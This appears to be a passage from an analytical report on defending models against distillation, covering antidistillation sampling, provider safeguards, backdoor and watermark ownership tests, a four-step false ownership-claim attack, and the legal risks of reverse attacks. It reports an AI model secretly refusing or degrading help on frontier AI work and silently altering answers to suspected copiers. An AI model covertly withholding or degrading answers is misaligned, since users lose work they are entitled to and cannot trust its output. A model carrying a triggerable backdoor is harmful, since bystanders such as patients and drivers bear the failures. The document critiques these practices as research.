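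LADS is also easy to detect, because a copier can send the same prompt from two new accounts and see whether the answers match. It is lossless only for customers who use one account, so a university that runs a large study through many accounts would get less varied answers. The paper suggests that providers offer such users a separate route.

### Thieves with larger models and more training

The tests so far used copiers much weaker than the companies accused in 2026:

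| Method | Teacher's parameters | Largest student | Countermeasures its designers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation Sampling | 7 billion | 3 billion | none |
| DOGe | 7 and 8 billion | about 1 billion | none |
| TARS | 7 and 12 billion | 3 billion | asking again |
| CALA | 7 billion | 3 billion | discarding surprising traces |
| LADS | 397 billion | 8 billion | none |

The student model in the s1 experiment had 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the largest student here. Misleading answers may also do less harm to a more capable student, since it can already produce more of the correct steps.

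All five methods were evaluated right after fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues tested Antidistillation Sampling against a copier that follows fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They used a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a student with 0.5 billion, and set the method to three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The altered traces made the student worse after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, however, students trained on traces from the two milder settings did almost as well as one trained on clean traces, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone.

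The harm lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher was hardly usable. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept. One likely reason the harm faded at weaker settings is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so the student drops the bad habits that led to wrong ones and keeps what it learned about solving problems.

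This is the most serious objection to Antidistillation Sampling, but the evidence comes from one very small Qwen model. Javaheri and colleagues warn that findings about reinforcement learning on some Qwen models don't carry over to other model families. They didn't run the test on DOGe, TARS, CALA or LADS. TARS might do better because it removes information, although their results with expanded summaries suggest that a student can do without much of that information.

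### What providers have done

Since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide most of their models' reasoning, they would have to apply these methods to summaries, final answers or records of coding sessions, where a mistake does more damage.

Anthropic may have considered using deception in coding sessions. In March 2026, source code leaked from Claude Code, the company's program for writing software with Claude. It contained a setting named for "fake tools", which suggests a decoy. If a provider added descriptions of tools that don't exist, a student model trained on records of the sessions might learn to call them. But Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, while Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, so the leaked code shows only that the setting existed, not what the servers did with it or which customers it affected.

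Anthropic was more open about its plans for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Its launch post, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, says that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests flagged as distillation and that users "will be informed whenever this occurs". Some reports, including WinBuzzer (2026), described a safeguard that could degrade or alter answers to suspected distillers without telling them, but Anthropic's own statements don't support this.

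The hidden safeguard placed limits on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as help with building the systems used to train large models, according to the system card, a long safety document published with the model. According to the passage Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, these limits would be invisible to the user, "unlike" those for distillation attempts. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that the methods included changing the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The two safeguards are easy to confuse because both were aimed at competitors, but someone copying the model by collecting its answers about law or mathematics wouldn't have triggered the hidden one.

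The secrecy caused a backlash within hours, according to Fortune (2026). Critics feared that it would interfere with academic research, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and announced on 11 June that it would visibly send these requests to Opus 4.8 as well. A visible switch is fairer to honest users, and a copier still gets answers only from the weaker model, but the copier can also see which prompts to reword.

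Three months later, in their September advisory, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommended the hidden approach against distillation. They urge AI companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" so that copiers gain less from them. CyberInsider reports that this advice applies when the provider is highly confident that it is facing such an attempt. The agencies suggest looking for signs such as business-scale traffic from a consumer subscription, or a new account that reaches its usage limit immediately.

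Altered responses would still have to pass the copiers' quality checks, which the same advisory describes. Checking final answers against known solutions would reveal little about methods like TARS or CALA, which are designed to keep those answers correct. A copier could learn more by sending the same prompts from a suspected account and a new one, then comparing the reasoning traces. If only the suspected account gets worse traces, the copier can abandon it.

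## Using the planted behaviour: proof, retaliation and harm to bystanders

If a suspect model gives the planted answer to triggered inputs, the owner can present this as evidence of copying or use the trigger to make the model fail. The evidence is only as reliable as the owner's estimate of how often models that were not copied from the owner's give the same answer. Making the model fail deliberately can harm people who had no part in the copying.

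### One test in numbers

Suppose an owner sends a suspect classifier 100 pictures with the trigger and decides beforehand to allege copying if at least 10 come back as the target class. This is the 10% threshold that Wang and colleagues suggest for HoneypotNet. Unrelated models put 2% of such pictures in the target class. If the pictures are independent trials, the chance that an innocent model reaches the threshold is

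P(X ≥ 10) = Σ_{k=10}^{100} C(100, k) · 0.02^k · 0.98^(100−k) ≈ 0.000034

where X is the number of hits and C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k pictures out of 100. That is one false accusation in about 29,000 tests of innocent models. The test would almost always catch a copy that responds to 30% of triggers, but it would miss a copy that responds to 10% of them nearly half the time.

The result depends heavily on the 2%, which is called the background rate:

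| Background rate | Chance that an innocent model gets 10 or more hits |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 3% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 5% | 1 in 35 |
| 10% | more than 1 in 2 |

Real background rates cover this whole range. Yang and colleagues tried ten kinds of trigger on unmarked clothing-image classifiers and found rates from 0% to 12.6%. At 12.6%, an innocent model would fail the test 83% of the time.

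### Trials that are not independent

The formula assumes that the results for the 100 pictures are independent. Suppose the pictures are really 20 photographs, each cropped in five slightly different ways, and the model always gives the five crops the same answer. An innocent model then gets at least 10 hits if two or more photographs produce hits. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98²⁰ − 20 · 0.02 · 0.98¹⁹, or about 6%, which raises the risk of a false accusation from 1 in 29,000 to 1 in 17.

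Innocent models also differ in how often they respond to triggers. Suppose 95% of them respond to 1% of triggers, while the other 5%, perhaps because of an older architecture, respond to 21%. The average is still 2%, but the test wrongly flags nearly every model in the smaller group, or about 5% of all innocent models. Sending more pictures doesn't prevent these false accusations, because it only measures the unusual model's response rate more precisely.

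More queries can make a badly calibrated test worse. Ma and colleagues tried an older text mark, which replaces words with synonyms, on students that had never trained on the teacher's answers. The test wrongly flagged these students in 76% to 80% of trials with 5 queries and in at least 99% with 20. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) describes a similar problem in tests of whether a record was in a model's training data. For some groups of records, the false-positive rate was up to several thousand times the overall rate.

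### Putting the chance into the mark

An owner can estimate the background rate by running the triggers on independent models trained for the same task, but this takes a lot of models. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 14% would still flag none of 20 innocent models about one time in 20. For large language models, few owners could afford to train even 20.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) discuss a related problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. An author who wants to prove that a company trained on their text has to show how the model would have behaved without it. Outsiders can't do this, because they don't know the rest of the training data and can't retrain the model. The paper's solution is to plant a randomly chosen mark in the text, so that the author can bound the chance of a false match without knowing how the model was trained.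 The author draws the mark from N equally likely ones and later ranks all N by how strongly the suspect model favours each. If the model is independent of the draw, the chance that the planted mark ranks among the top k is at most k/N.

For the planted statement "x137 = 666", the owner would draw the value of x137 at random from 000 to 999. An innocent model would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking the drawn value first. This holds even if models favour 666, because the owner is equally likely to draw any other number.

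The same reasoning applies to the watermark that Poursiami and colleagues tested, in which a secret key gives each of 50 triggers a random label. With ten equally likely classes, a model independent of the key has a one in ten chance of matching each label. This holds for any architecture, and even for a model that gives all 50 triggers the same answer. Such a model has about a 1 in 13,500 chance of matching 15 or more labels.

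That watermark rarely survives extraction. HoneypotNet's backdoor does survive, but it has a single target class for all inputs. Even drawing that class at random from ten would guarantee nothing better than a 1 in 10 false-alarm rate. The owner also computes the trigger instead of drawing it at random, so tests on independent models are still necessary.

### Innocent models among many suspects

An innocent model has a 1 in 29,000 chance of failing the test, but the chance that a model that failed is innocent also depends on how many innocent models the owner tests. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, only one of which is a copy, and the background rate is 5%. About 28 innocent models will fail along with the copy, so 28 of the 29 accusations will be wrong. Even at a background rate of 2%, there is a 3% chance that at least one innocent model will fail. An owner who already has other evidence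 against one company, such as suspicious accounts, can rely on a failed test much more than an owner who tests every rival on the market.

### Triggers made to incriminate

These calculations assume an honest owner. A dishonest accuser can query an existing model, compute adversarial examples that it gets wrong, and then claim that those errors are a planted mark. The usual remedy is to require the accuser to publish a cryptographic commitment, which is a timestamped fingerprint of the accuser's model and triggers, before the suspect model exists. Poursiami and colleagues use a similar commitment for their key.

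Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that advance commitment isn't enough. Their accuser knows what task future rivals will work on and has similar data, but has never seen the suspect model. The attack has four steps:

1. The accuser trains a model for the task, plus between two and ten helper models.
2. The accuser alters 100 pictures slightly so that all these models misclassify them.
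3. The accuser publishes a timestamped commitment to the main model and the pictures.
4. When a rival releases a model, the accuser reveals the pictures. The rival's model makes many of the same mistakes, because adversarial examples often transfer between models.

The researchers tested six ways of proving ownership. For each, a judge set the threshold halfway between the results for innocent models and those for real copies. Every false claim succeeded. For entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 32.9%, and an innocent model with a different architecture and different training data gave the claimed answer to 69.3% of the pictures. Altering the pictures took less than 20 minutes on one graphics card, excluding the time to train the helper models. A false claim could succeed even when the accuser's own model was clearly worse than the rival's, with 75.0% accuracy against 86.3%.

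They also made a false claim against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises features of faces. Rekognition gave the claimed answer to 68.4% of the pictures, but the task had only two classes, so an unrelated model would agree fairly often. Under one of the six methods, an innocent model matched 55% of an honest owner's triggers.

*FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same weakness in fingerprints, which are triggers that an owner computes from an unmodified model instead of planting them. It proposes tying each fingerprint to a fixed target, which gives the accuser less freedom to choose convenient answers.

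The attack is a problem for HoneypotNet because an honest owner also computes a transferable adversarial pattern on their own model. A judge couldn't tell the honest owner from the dishonest accuser by looking at how the trigger was made. The judge could distinguish them only by testing the trigger on independent models, which the honest owner's trigger should rarely fool.

### What a neutral verifier can do

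Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and reject any claim that would make all of them look stolen. This check also needs the advance commitment, because without it the accuser can tune the triggers to fool only the suspect model. An accuser who brings many claims might learn enough about the judge's models to get around them, so the judge should limit the number of claims or charge for them.

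Alternatively, the judge can choose the triggers, which prevents the accuser from trying many keys and registering the most useful one. Someone who tried 100,000 keys for the 50-label watermark would expect to find about seven that a given innocent model matches at least 15 times. But for a watermark, the owner then has to involve the judge before training every model, although few models will ever be disputed.

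An innocent developer could try to protect a model in advance through adversarial training. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the share of matching answers from 94.3% to 32.5%, which would still have exceeded the 29.0% threshold for the ordinary backdoor watermark. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training.

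Some verification rules put a further burden on developers who have done nothing wrong. *DAWN* (2019) gives wrong answers to a small fraction of each API customer's queries and registers these answers as that customer's watermark. An accused developer can rebut the claim only if they published a fingerprint of their own model before the accuser did. A small company that had never heard of the system would have no defence. An accuser could also alter the recorded queries to incriminate a developer. Customers could prevent this by signing their queries, unless one of them was helping the accuser.

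### Marks that arrive innocently

A real mark can reach a developer who never queried the victim, because people post language models' answers on forums and in public data sets, and developers collect training text from the web. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined company that removes every Harry Potter book from its training data. Its model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an invented name such as "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles also mention the name.

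Drawing the mark at random doesn't solve this problem. The k/N guarantee applies only to models that are independent of the draw, so it doesn't cover a model trained on text that repeats the mark. A match then shows that the victim's answers influenced the suspect model, but it doesn't show who collected them or whether anyone broke the terms of service.

Publication makes a mark less useful as evidence. "x137 = 666" now appears in a research paper, so a future model could learn it from there. The same would happen to a trigger phrase that an owner revealed in court and journalists reported.

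A developer's model can also inherit a mark from another model. A hospital software company might download an open model, unaware that its maker had trained it on stolen answers, and adapt it to its own records. A mark can survive in a copy of a copy, as Mei and colleagues' T2S watermark did. The test would then correctly identify the company's model as a descendant of the victim, even though the company wasn't the thief.

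Giving each account a different mark lets the owner tell which account received the answers, though the account holder may have published or sold them. The amount of marked text is also useful evidence. Ma and colleagues trained each student model on hundreds of planted statements, so a couple of forum posts would probably not have the same effect, but a public data set of several thousand answers might.

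### When a copy obeys the trigger

Wang and colleagues also want owners to use the trigger to make the copy fail, a tactic they call a reverse attack. An owner who adds the trigger only to their own queries harms nobody. To disrupt the copier's business, someone has to put the trigger into other people's pictures, for example by tampering with a hospital's scans or sticking patches on road signs.

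If the backdoor were triggered in a deployed copy, patients and road users would suffer most. A copied medical classifier could send sick patients home if the backdoor makes it answer "healthy", or cause unnecessary biopsies if the answer is "diseased". A driving system could miss a stop sign, as in Gu and colleagues' experiment, or see one that isn't there and brake suddenly in fast traffic. The owner can't choose an answer that is safe for every picture, and can't test how the finished product reacts to a wrong one, because they don't know what the copier has built.

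A backdoor could also activate by accident. Suppose one in every 100,000 ordinary pictures resembles the trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor (an invented rate). In a car that analyses ten pictures a second, this would happen about once every three hours. A system that combines several pictures before it acts would ignore many of these errors, but the owner cannot know whether the copier built such a system.

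If the trigger leaks during an ownership test or in court, anyone can use it to activate the backdoor in the stolen copies. The owner can retrain their own honeypot layer, but they can't repair the copies, which may already be running in products made by companies that don't know about the dispute.

A similar attempt to punish copying harmed bystanders in 2014. FTDI, which makes USB chips, released a driver that disabled counterfeit versions of them. Many people had unknowingly bought devices containing counterfeits, and their devices stopped working. FTDI withdrew the driver after protests.

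### Whether the threat deters

Wang and colleagues argue that a copier who doesn't know about the backdoor risks deploying a model that makes errors and damages the copier's reputation. They expect this risk to force the copier to abandon the model. Copying stops being worthwhile when the expected cost of failure exceeds the savings. If copying saves $1 million and a public failure would cost $20 million, this happens once the copier puts the chance of failure above 5%.

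The argument has some merit, and it doesn't depend on a reliable backdoor. An owner could even announce that some answers are altered without altering any. But copiers consider only their own losses, and patients or drivers may bear much of the $20 million. A copier who uses the model internally, or who works in a country where victims can't easily sue, has less to lose. Copiers can also keep copying and reduce the threat by cleaning the model and testing it more carefully.

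A mark used only to recognise a stolen copy also deters copying, because it exposes the copier to lawsuits and sanctions, and it does so without making the copy misread scans or road signs. A backdoor that causes failures would have to deter enough additional copying to justify the additional danger. Wang and colleagues provide no evidence on how copiers would respond, and they don't discuss the copy's users.

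Owners who alter answers only for suspected copiers will also make mistakes. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 100 belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90 of the copiers but wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts. About 1,000 honest customers would be flagged, making up 92% of all flagged accounts. Customers who are openly blocked can complain, but those secretly given worse answers may put them into their own products and never learn why the products fail. The American agencies advise secretly giving worse answers only when the provider is highly confident, but when copiers are this rare, even an accurate detector may not justify that confidence.

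### What the law might say

No court appears to have ruled on whether an owner may plant a backdoor in a copy of its model, or use one to make the copy fail. Lawyers would have to argue from older cases about hacking, disabled software and traps.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information or code and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation, and nearly every computer connected to the internet is protected. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A classifier that misreads scans on command is arguably impaired in this sense. The owner would reply that it only answered queries, and that the copier chose to train on the answers. It could also cite *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court said the Act's definitions of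 damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files.

Intent would matter a great deal, because an owner who plants a mark for recognition can say it never meant to impair anything, while one who advertises a reverse attack can't. The Act also allows some private lawsuits, including over damage that could impair a patient's diagnosis or treatment. In Britain, section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts by someone who is only reckless about impairing a program. Sending triggered pictures to a suspect's public API as an ordinary customer carries much less risk under either law, though it may break the suspect's terms of service.

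Courts have sometimes let suppliers disable software without first suing. In *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farwell Implement* (1991), a federal court in Minnesota sided with a supplier that had remotely switched off a customer's software after the customer stopped paying. But in *Werner v. Lewis* (1992), a New York court held a programmer liable for hiding code that shut down a law firm's system. A provider could disclose in its contract that it may alter answers to suspected copiers. This would help against a copier who accepted the terms, but not against the copy's users, who never agreed to them.

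Legal scholars have long been wary of such self-help. Julie Cohen, in *Copyright and the Jurisprudence of Self-Help* (1998), objected to rules that would let suppliers enforce their own view of their rights by disabling software, without going to court. Orin Kerr, in *Virtual Crime, Virtual Deterrence* (2005), argued against letting hacking victims strike back, because they often can't identify the attacker and a third party could trick them into hitting someone innocent. A malicious company could use planted marks for the same trick by collecting marked answers and posting them where a rival will gather training data. The owner would then accuse or sabotage the rival.

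The law on physical traps is even less favourable to owners. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a couple had set a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door in their unoccupied farmhouse. It wounded a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against the couple. If the law protects a thief from a dangerous trap, a patient harmed by a backdoor who had nothing to do with the theft should have a stronger claim. The comparison is inexact because the shotgun fired by itself, while a backdoor usually needs someone to supply the trigger.

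An injured patient would probably first sue whoever sold the copied classifier. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim model's owner didn't make or sell the copy, so a claim against the owner may fit negligence better than product liability. The patient would argue that the harm was foreseeable, and an owner who designed the model to fail would find that hard to deny.

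The owner has more direct duties to its own customers. Deliberately wrong answers may breach the contract or a promise about quality, though American contracts often exclude such promises. If the owner advertises accurate answers and secretly degrades them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat this as deceptive. The FTC has acted over hidden copy protection before. In 2005, customers discovered that music CDs from Sony BMG secretly installed software that limited copying and exposed their computers to attack. Under a 2007 settlement with the FTC, the company agreed to pay customers up to $150 each to repair the damage.
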